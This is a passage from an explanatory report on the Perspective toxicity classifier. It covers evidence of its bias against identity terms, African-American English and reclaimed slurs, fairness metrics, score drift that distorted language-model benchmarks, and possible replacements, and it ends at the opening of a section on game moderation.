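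There is some evidence that Perspective's scores do reflect incivility. Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020), in *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, asked people how often they were uncivil in political discussions online and compared the answers with Perspective's scores for their posts. People who admitted to more incivility tended to write posts that Perspective scored as more uncivil. Two of the researchers, Dixon and Thain, had helped to develop Perspective, but the result isn't surprising. Random errors partly cancel out when one averages many posts by the same person, so scores can help to compare people even if they are unreliable for single posts. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as higher scores for a particular group's way of speaking.

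The best defence of Perspective is that Jigsaw built it to help moderators sort comments, which is a less demanding use of a score. A moderator who reads the comment before acting can overrule the score, and often has context that the model lacked. The imaginary classifier is flawed but still useful, because a moderator could find 80 percent of the toxic messages by reading only the 280 it flagged, less than 3 percent of the total. It matters little to the moderator whether those messages are toxic because they are rude or because they drive people away.

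Jigsaw also warned users about some of the limits. It advised against fully automatic moderation, told users not to judge a person's character by the scores, for example by adding them to user profiles, and discouraged sites from relying on the experimental attributes. Hartmann and colleagues, among Perspective's strongest critics, acknowledge that its faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be worse, but outsiders have less evidence to judge them by.

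Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also outperformed academic hate speech models on real-world data, though it still performed very poorly. Many of those models had done well on their own researchers' test sets, which suggests that weak validity was a problem for the whole field. The comparison also didn't quite match what Perspective was built to detect, since hate speech targets people for characteristics such as race or religion, while toxicity includes ordinary rudeness.

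This defence works best for the comments that a moderator reads. A site that approves low-scoring comments in bulk, as the Moderator software allowed, relies on the scores for everything it doesn't read. Those unread comments are likely to include veiled threats, sarcastic praise and insults that only their targets recognise.

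## Whose speech do toxicity classifiers misjudge?

According to Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87 percent, while sentences such as "I am a man" scored lowest. Besides raising false alarms like this one, classifiers also miss abuse, and the groups whose abuse they miss are not always those whose harmless speech they flag most.

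### How identity words came to look toxic

Jigsaw traced the false alarms to its training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), which examined a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The researchers compared how often identity words appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. About 10 percent of the comments were toxic, so these frequencies give a rough estimate of what share of the comments containing each word were toxic.

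| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The estimate for "gay" is close to an actual count. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) found 868 comments containing the word in the released data, and 57.4 percent of them were toxic.

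On these pages, a comment with the word "gay" was more likely to be toxic than not. A model trained on them learns to raise its score whenever the word appears, because that brings its scores closer to the labels. Other words in a long comment can lower the score again, but "I am a gay man" has almost no other words that could do so. Toxic comments also tend to be short, which raises the score of a short sentence further.

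A model can learn to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity even if raters label every comment correctly, because few of the harmless comments it learns from contain the word. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels for accuracy, but users still found the problem. The ordinary test set hadn't revealed it because the test comments came from the same source and had the same imbalance, so a model relying on the word still scored well.

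The effect of a false alarm depended on the site's threshold. Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, slides from a talk about Jigsaw's work, lists scores from a model trained without any correction. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a sentence defining a Muslim as someone who practises Islam scored 0.46. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most users set thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, so many would have flagged the festival sentence but not the definition. A site that ranked comments by score, however, would have put both below ordinary small talk.

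Jigsaw first responded publicly that Perspective "will naturally improve over time" (Fortune, 2017). More comments from the same source wouldn't have helped, because they would have had the same imbalance. Jigsaw had to add examples chosen to correct it.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages containing identity words from Wikipedia articles and assumed that they were harmless. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5 percent were. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts with that word down to the average for comments of similar length. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 short comments with a certain word are toxic, compared with 20 percent of all short comments. Adding 200 harmless short passages with that word lowers the share to 60 out of 300, or 20 percent.

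The researchers tested the repair on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting identity words into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". They also gave a control model 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, to check that any improvement didn't come simply from having more data. For each identity word, they measured how far its error rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences.

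| | Original model | Control | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total differences in false alarms | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Total differences in missed abuse | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The totals are too large for a single model, so they presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the false-alarm rate for a typical word differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and 11 after it, a reduction of less than a third. The repair caused almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments and did not make missed abuse more uneven across words.

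Jigsaw used the same method on Perspective itself. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, measuring false alarms and missed abuse separately. The measure for false alarms is the AUC for harmless sentences that mention a group and toxic sentences that don't. A low value means that the model often scores harmless mentions of the group as more toxic than real abuse. The measure for missed abuse is the AUC for toxic sentences that mention the group and harmless sentences that don't.

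| Word | False-alarm AUC, first version | False-alarm AUC, sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5. Given a harmless sentence with the word and a toxic one without it, the first version gave the harmless sentence the higher score more often than not. It rarely missed abuse in these simple sentences. Among the 20 words with the worst results, the lowest AUC for that error was 0.94, for "straight".

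Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences with one another, which showed how much bias remained. In the first version, a harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than a harmless sentence from the rest of the test set in about 98 percent of pairs. In the sixth version, it did so in about 97 percent. The word still raised the score, but by less, so fewer harmless sentences scored above toxic ones.

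Results on real comments were less impressive, and the method seems to have helped mainly where Jigsaw applied it. Borkan and colleagues used 1.8 million comments from online forums, and had people mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. The sixth version did better than the first on comments of fewer than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples, but about the same on comments of all lengths taken together. Even among short comments, results didn't improve for mentions of black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples.

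Jigsaw released the comments and in 2019 ran a public competition to find better methods, which attracted more than 3,000 teams. The score combined overall AUC with three AUCs for each identity group. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias in Toxic Comment Detection* (2019) explains that the organisers combined the results for nine groups with a power mean,

*M* = ((1/9) Σ *m*ₛᵖ)^(1/*p*),

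where *m*ₛ is the AUC for group *s*. If *p* is negative, the worst results count most. With eight groups at 0.95 and one at 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91, but with *p* = −5 the power mean is 0.83, so a team couldn't easily make up for failing one group by doing well on the others. According to Vasserman, the winners used BERT and gave some training examples more weight depending on the identities mentioned.

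AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports that the New York Times ran a similar experiment on the tool and told its moderators the results. This is a modest but useful safeguard, because a moderator who knows about the bias can discount a high score on a comment about a gay film festival.

### Dialect

These repairs concern the groups that a comment mentions, but a classifier can also misjudge the way a group speaks, whatever the topic. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African-American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

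Sap and colleagues used two sets of tweets that researchers often train classifiers on. The first has about 25,000 tweets, collected by searching for terms from a database of hate speech and labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second has about 100,000, labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. They then trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors across dialects on tweets it hadn't seen.

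| Training data | Error | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First set | Wrongly called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second set | Wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second set | Wrongly called none | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The "offensive" and "abusive" rows mostly measure false alarms, and the other two mostly measure missed abuse. The match isn't exact, because the top row also includes hate speech that the first classifier labeled merely offensive, and the bottom row also includes spam that the second labeled "none". The classifiers raised far more false alarms for people writing in African-American English and more often missed abuse in White-aligned English.

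This did not show in overall accuracy. The first classifier correctly labeled 94.3 percent of the tweets in African-American English and only 87.5 percent of those in White-aligned English. More than three-quarters of the tweets in that dataset were offensive, so a classifier that readily labels tweets offensive will usually be right there, but it will be wrong much more often in ordinary conversation.

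When Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on a much larger collection of ordinary tweets, the classifiers gave tweets in African-American English an average 39 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 19 percent for tweets in White-aligned English. The gap was smaller in tweets from people who had reported their own race, at 20 percent for Black users and 13.5 percent for white users. Neither collection had toxicity labels, so these differences are evidence of bias only if the groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues state as an assumption.

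The evidence about Perspective itself is mixed. The correlation between its scores and African-American English was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but only 0.06 in the ordinary tweets and 0.04 for authors who had said they were Black. Perspective's average effect on everyday tweets may therefore have been small, even if it was severe for particular phrases.

### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

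A classifier can misjudge identity words because its training examples are unbalanced, even if their labels are correct, but with dialect the labels themselves are in doubt. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgements per tweet in each. Workers saw either the tweet alone, the tweet with its likely dialect, or the tweet with its author's likely race.

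| Tweets in African-American English | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could offend someone": yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Offends me": yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. So annotators labeled the same words differently depending on what they knew about the author, and a model trained on the first group's labels would raise more false alarms.

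The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from better understanding. The instructions stated that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some workers may have just followed that guidance or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment didn't compare their judgements with those of people who speak the dialect. The results also don't show whether the workers began to excuse tweets that really were abusive.

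Still, the experiment suggests why Jigsaw's earlier repair wouldn't work here. Wikipedia articles aren't written in African-American English, and asking the same raters to label more tweets would produce more of the same labels. A developer would need to hire annotators who know the dialect or give other annotators more context. When Fortune (2019) asked about the findings, Jigsaw's representative said that "context really matters" but didn't say where its annotators came from.

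### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

Some groups use words among themselves that would be abusive from an outsider. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists.

The comparison probably combines both kinds of error. Drag queens often trade insults playfully, which linguists call mock impoliteness, and Perspective scored the insults as if they were sincere. White nationalists can argue for their views without swearing or insulting anyone, and a classifier that detects rudeness will give such tweets low scores. But account averages don't show how many tweets of either kind the tool misjudged, and some of the drag queens' jokes may have been rude by Jigsaw's definition.

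Dias Oliva and colleagues argue that mock impoliteness helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility, and call this a pro-social function. A toxicity classifier can mistake these insults for hostility, and a prosocial classifier that rules out any message containing an insult would likewise miss the support.

VentureBeat reports that Perspective recognised only 54 percent of reclaimed slurs. If that means it correctly treated 54 percent of these uses as harmless, the other 46 percent were false alarms. Exempting the words would let real attacks through, because harmless and hostile uses often differ only in who is speaking to whom.

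Classifiers can also miss abuse aimed at the same groups. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective over-flagged LGBTQ speech and reclaimed slurs but missed much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups. Both errors can occur because the words that raise a score may appear in friendly messages and be absent from hostility that depends on background knowledge.

### Differences between languages

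Perspective scored German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, according to work that Hartmann and colleagues cite. German speakers would therefore have faced more false alarms at the same threshold. Another study they cite found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have missed the Hindi insult.

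The two problems need different solutions. If German scores are consistently too high, a site can set a higher threshold for German. Lowering the threshold for Hindi to 0.10 would catch the insult, but it would probably also flag a lot of harmless text. The model has to learn the word instead, which requires examples and annotators who understand them. Outsiders can't establish what caused such gaps, because Jigsaw didn't document the annotation well enough to separate the effects of the raters, their instructions and the text they saw.

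### Newer models and game chat

A newer classifier may make the same errors. Detoxify, for example, was also trained on Jigsaw's data. According to its documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, it may score profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

Language models built for moderation, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, let the operator describe the rules in a prompt. An operator could write that reclaimed slurs between friends are acceptable and include the earlier conversation. This addresses one cause of the false alarms, but whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as abuse, and the model may still associate a dialect with hostility because of its training data. Small checks of overall agreement can't show whether it does. The 100 messages that people checked in the Twitch study, for example, are far too few to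 compare false alarms between groups of speakers.

Using a language model to clean up labels has a similar weakness. Ubisoft kept only the examples on which the model and the annotators agreed. This removes examples that only one of them mislabeled, but if both mislabel a message because of its dialect, the wrong label stays.

There is little direct evidence from games. ToxBuster's false positives included mentions of racial groups, which fits the pattern with identity words, though some of those flags may have been justified. Ubisoft's later model had a much higher F1 score in German than in Japanese, but F1 combines false alarms and undetected abuse, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two Japanese players faced more often. Chat logs also rarely record a player's race or dialect, so a studio would have to ask players, or estimate dialect from their words as Sap and colleagues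 did, before it could compare error rates across groups.

### Equal error rates or calibrated scores?

Dixon et al. and Borkan et al. judged their models by a standard close to equalised odds, which requires the same false-alarm rate and the same rate of missed abuse for every group. Another reasonable standard is calibration within each group, which means that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of toxicity whichever group a comment mentions. An imperfect classifier generally can't meet both standards when comments mentioning some groups are toxic more often than comments mentioning others.

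Base rates did differ in Jigsaw's forum data. About 15 percent of comments that mentioned men were toxic, compared with 28 percent of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Suppose a classifier has the same error rates for both groups, catching 80 percent of toxic comments and wrongly flagging 5 percent of harmless ones. By the precision formula given earlier, 74 percent of its flags would be correct for comments that mention men, and 86 percent for those that mention gay or lesbian people.

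Now suppose that another classifier gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.05, and that both are calibrated for each group. To match the base rates, it must give the high score to about 13 percent of comments about men and 31 percent of comments about gay people. Treating the high score as a flag produces these errors:

| Comments about | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
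| Men | 3% | 29% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 9% | 12% |

The scores are equally trustworthy for both groups, yet harmless comments about gay people are almost three times as likely to set off a false alarm, and abuse of men is more than twice as likely to go unnoticed. The reason is visible in a rearrangement of the precision formula. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and precision *p*, the false-alarm rate is

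*f* = *r* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If a toxicity classifier has the same recall and precision for two groups, it must wrongly flag a larger share of the non-toxic messages from the group with the higher proportion of toxic messages, unless it makes no false alarms.

Which standard matters more depends on what happens to a flagged comment. If a site deletes it, equal false-alarm rates keep people who discuss gay topics from losing a larger share of their harmless comments than others do. A moderator who reads every flagged comment may care more that comments with the same score are equally likely to be toxic. Dixon and colleagues point out that bias can even help harmless comments containing "gay", because they appear sooner if moderators review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones straight away.

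An operator could also equalise the error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. This is feasible for groups mentioned in the text, but setting thresholds by speakers' race or dialect would require the operator to collect or guess personal information. Equal error rates and calibration also both depend on the labels being correct. If annotators mistake harmless dialect for abuse, the measured base rate of abuse among its speakers is too high, and a classifier can have equal error rates or perfect calibration while repeating the annotators' mistake.

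## What happened when researchers and AI developers made Perspective their standard?

Jigsaw built Perspective for moderators, but researchers and AI developers soon found other uses for it. Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases, followed some citations, and found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Eighteen were critiques, and the team sorted the other 223 by how they used Perspective.

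| Use | Papers | What Perspective did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83 | Served as a comparison for other toxicity or hate speech classifiers |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 | Scored text that the models wrote |
| Social measurement | 50 | Measured toxicity in large collections of posts |
| Training-data filter | 29 | Marked text to remove before a language model learned from it |

The categories overlap somewhat. When a language model repeated the sorting as a check, its category matched the human reviewer's for only 80 percent of papers.

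In the baseline papers, researchers tested Perspective itself, but in the other 140 they treated its scores as measurements, so its mistakes became part of their findings. In some of the social studies, researchers set out to study hate speech or political incivility but measured toxicity, without mentioning the difference. Hartmann and colleagues also cite research in which Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level, so a study that used it to track antisemitism would probably miss most politely worded antisemitism.

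Researchers had practical reasons to choose Perspective. It was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and had Google's backing. Once the main benchmarks relied on it, researchers also had to use it to compare new results with old ones.

### A test for language models

The most influential of these benchmarks, *RealToxicityPrompts*, appeared in 2020, when language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 mostly continued whatever text they received. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which Perspective then scored.

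The researchers reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, the toxicity probability was 0.87 after toxic prompts and 0.50 after non-toxic ones.

The second figure means that GPT-3 produced at least one toxic result in 25 continuations about half the time, not that half of its continuations were toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7 percent chance per continuation would be enough to produce that figure. That rate is still high for a commercial product. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model tested on the same prompts with Perspective, warns that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic.

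Perspective was trained on comments written by people, and its scores were less reliable for machine-written text. Three of the researchers rated 100 web documents and 100 continuations by GPT-2. Their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for the documents, but only 0.65 for the continuations.

### The same text gets a new score

Toxicity classifiers need retraining because slang changes, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. But it didn't announce every update, and users couldn't go back to an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by sending old text through the service again.

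In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the 100,000 prompts from 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49 percent drop, though the counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A remark about "assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. A model that works with whole words would handle rare names and invented compounds poorly, so Jigsaw may have moved English to the byte-based model described earlier. But these examples are among the largest changes, and the typical prompt's score may have changed for less obvious reasons.

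Even when Perspective's new scores are more accurate, comparing them with old ones can mislead researchers. Researchers developing a way to make language models less toxic often copy the results of rival methods from earlier papers. If Perspective has become more lenient since then, the new method looks better even if its output is no less toxic. One method, UDDIA, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent when its developers published it in late 2022. A few months later, the figure for the same text was 23.6 percent using Perspective's new scores. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such a large difference.

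HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that adds new language models as they appear, had the same weakness because it kept the scores each model received when it was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd. Its toxic share had fallen only from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, so many models were too close together for their exact ranks to mean much. The models with the least toxic output hardly changed rank.

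Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. Perspective now scores about 10,000 of the prompts labelled toxic in 2020 as harmless, such as the one about the football club. These prompts probably lead to harmless continuations, which makes a model seem to respond well to toxic prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic.

They recommend that researchers record the date of scoring and rescore old output before comparing it with new output. Benchmark maintainers could also keep a fixed set of sentences, score them again whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the sentences' scores have changed. Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after 31 December 2026, so Hartmann and colleagues have published the scores it gave between May and August 2026 to 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use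 these scores to compare a new classifier with the last version of Perspective, but not to score new text or recover earlier versions.

### What low scores achieved and what they cost

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested what happens when developers try to make a language model's toxicity scores as low as possible. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three methods of lowering its scores.

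The first method filtered the training data. The researchers removed every page with a Perspective score above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85 percent of the pages, 0.1 kept 57 percent, and 0.05 kept 22 percent. The second method filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate BERT-based classifier picked the first one that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third method, PPLM, adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote, to steer it away from text that a small classifier associated with toxicity.

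The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

By this measure, the methods had almost solved the problem. Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people judge each of 300 continuations per setting, using the same labels as Perspective's raters. The average human rating had also fallen, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But high scores had become much less reliable. After the strongest interventions, people judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

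This is partly the base-rate effect again. As a language model writes less abuse, a larger share of the remaining flags will be mistakes, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Many of these mistakes were texts containing identity words. After the strictest training filter, 30 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Pushing the scores down further might therefore have removed more harmless text but little abuse.

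The human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The annotators' agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, about the same as in the Wikipedia study. Sap and colleagues had told annotators about the author's dialect, but Welbl and colleagues didn't, because they thought a language model has no identity that would make a reclaimed slur safe.

Filtering also raised the model's loss, which means it became worse at predicting text. After the strictest filter, its loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Loss rose by 7 percent on the least toxic pages and by 34 percent on the most toxic. Some developers might want a model to be worse at predicting toxic text, but a model that has seen little abuse may also be worse at recognising it. The F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal representations fell from 0.78 to 0.73. People found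 the model's writing about as grammatical and easy to understand as before.

Filtering hurt the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) likewise found that detoxified models became worse at understanding and completing African-American English.

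Perspective's scores for the finished model were also misleading about dialect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and compared results from the strictest training filter with human ratings of 100 continuations per group.

| Prompts in | Chance of a toxic continuation, by Perspective | Average human toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|
| African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 |

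The columns measure different things, so only the dialects within each column can be compared. Perspective's scores suggest that the model still responded more abusively to African-American English. People saw no such difference, although a small one might not show up in a sample of 100.

A developer who checks only the average loss can overlook this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least *ε*, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most

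−ln(*ε*) / *n*.

If a filter lets through only one in 20 texts about women actors, the loss on a 100-token text about them rises by at most 0.03. That increase is easy to miss, even though such texts have almost vanished from the model's output. A large increase in loss for one group is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small increase doesn't rule it out.

### When one tool does every job

AI developers used Perspective's scores to label training data for other classifiers, to remove pages from language models' training text, and to grade the finished models' output. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have filtered training data with Perspective, and that Cohere has used a related method.

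Suppose a language model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 20 are toxic. Perspective flags 15 of these but misses the other 5, which are hateful but politely worded. It also wrongly flags 30 harmless continuations that mention gay people. The measured toxicity rate is therefore 4.5 percent, although the true rate is 2 percent. The developer then filters the training data with Perspective until the model writes nothing that Perspective flags. The measured rate falls to zero, but the 5 hateful continuations remain and the model has stopped writing about gay people.

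The final test can't reveal either problem, because it uses the same judgements that caused them. A model that discussed gay people normally and never wrote anything hateful would score worse. Using a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Welbl and colleagues chose a separate classifier for their output filter so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and score the text, but they trained it on comments that Jigsaw had released, with Jigsaw's labels. Only the human ratings showed how many of the remaining flags were wrong.

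It is less clear how often the full loop occurred. Hartmann and colleagues assigned each paper one main use, so their counts don't show how many models went through both filtering and grading by Perspective. They acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative and that they haven't measured its size. Welbl and colleagues' experiment shows that the effect can be large when developers filter heavily, but the damage was much smaller at a threshold of 0.2, which kept most of the pages.

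### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements, some technical and some about governance, for whatever replaces Perspective in research. The requirements can also be grouped by purpose.

| Purpose | Requirement | What the tool or its operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| A meaningful score | Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
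| | Context | Consider who is speaking, who the target is and what came before |
| | Uncertainty | Give a score that reflects how far people agree |
| | Languages | Test each language and report its results separately |
| | Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Results that others can check | Reproducibility | Give each version a name that researchers can cite and use again |
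| | Transparency | Publish the model, its training data and the annotation instructions |
| | Accountability | Have outsiders audit the tool continuously, and publish what they find and what changes |
| Control of the tool | Independence | Keep it open-source, free of any one company and separate from the models it grades |
| | Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service |

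Independence is the requirement that would break the loop. Perspective came closer to meeting the uncertainty requirement than Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, because its training targets reflected how much raters agreed. The later adjustment of its scores obscured this.

How much each requirement matters depends on the user. A moderation team can use a model that changes if it retests its threshold now and then, but a researcher who wants to know whether a forum has become more toxic since 2020 must either use the same model throughout or rescore all the comments at once.

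Hartmann and colleagues have not built such a tool or estimated its cost. Funding is a serious obstacle, because research grants are short and someone would have to keep revalidating the classifier as language changes. A company can hand over a tool instead of closing it, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and annotation guidelines, but Jigsaw mentioned no such plan in its closing notice.

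### The available replacements

Detoxify, made by Unitary, is the most used open alternative. Anyone can download it and keep a copy, so Unitary can't silently change a researcher's results or shut it down. Researchers still have to note exactly which copy they used. On the page for one version, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Unitary warns that the models on the sharing site Hugging Face give different results from its own software.

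Detoxify does less well on validity because Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, but Unitary publishes separate results for six of the seven, with AUCs from 0.89 for Italian to 0.97 for Turkish (Unitary's *detoxify 0.5.2* (2024)). The model also relies heavily on single words. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7 percent, but 0.05 percent when "stupid" is removed.

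OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, like Perspective, and a single company controls it. It scores text in thirteen fixed categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, none of which covers ordinary rudeness. The violence category includes any text that depicts death or injury, so it might flag a lot of normal chat in a shooter.

Hartmann and colleagues object that developers call the endpoint by a general name, "omni-moderation-latest", so the model can change while the name stays the same. This is slightly too harsh, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) identifies a dated version, which researchers can at least cite. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI promised that scores would be more consistent across future models. But in its current guide, *Moderation*, OpenAI says that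 it plans to keep upgrading the model and that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. That is a clearer warning than Perspective's users got, but researchers still can't repeat an old measurement once the old version is gone.

OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for each category but describes the training data only in general terms. Outsiders therefore have much less to examine than they had with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's openness made its faults unusually visible. A service that developers switch to may have fewer known faults only because fewer people have been able to study it. OpenAI also built its moderation model on GPT-4o, so using that model to grade OpenAI's other models could bring back the problem of shared mistakes.

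Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take their rules from a prompt, offer the most freedom. A researcher can download one, write a definition of toxicity that suits the study and save both. This should make the result repeatable, but Hartmann and colleagues find that people track prompts no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Each new prompt also creates a new measurement that someone has to check against human judgement. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity.

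A general language model may be good enough for moderation. Staff at Discourse now direct users of its Perspective plugin to such a model, citing flexibility and lower costs. For research, Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, or a calibrated open-weight classifier alongside them, and publishing the model's version, settings and prompt.

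## Has automated moderation made players behave better?

Game companies have published impressive results for their moderation systems, but the results measure different things. A company might count the messages its system flags, the players who experience abuse, the offenders who reoffend, or the players who keep playing. Any of these numbers can change without the others changing.

The number of flags can rise without any change in how players speak, because an operator who monitors more voice chat or adds a language will usually flag more abuse. Player reports have a similar weakness. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015), a study of a few million reports from League of Legends, found that players seldom report abuse but report much more when the game explicitly asks them to. A new reminder on the results screen could therefore make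 a game suddenly look more toxic.

Players experience less abuse if they turn off voice chat, even if the abusive players don't change their behaviour. Recorded repeat offences fall if penalised players reform, but also if they quit, switch to a second account or learn to disguise their insults. Player retention depends on rival games and new content as well as on abuse, and good moderation can lower retention by driving offenders away.

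### Riot's figures from 2015

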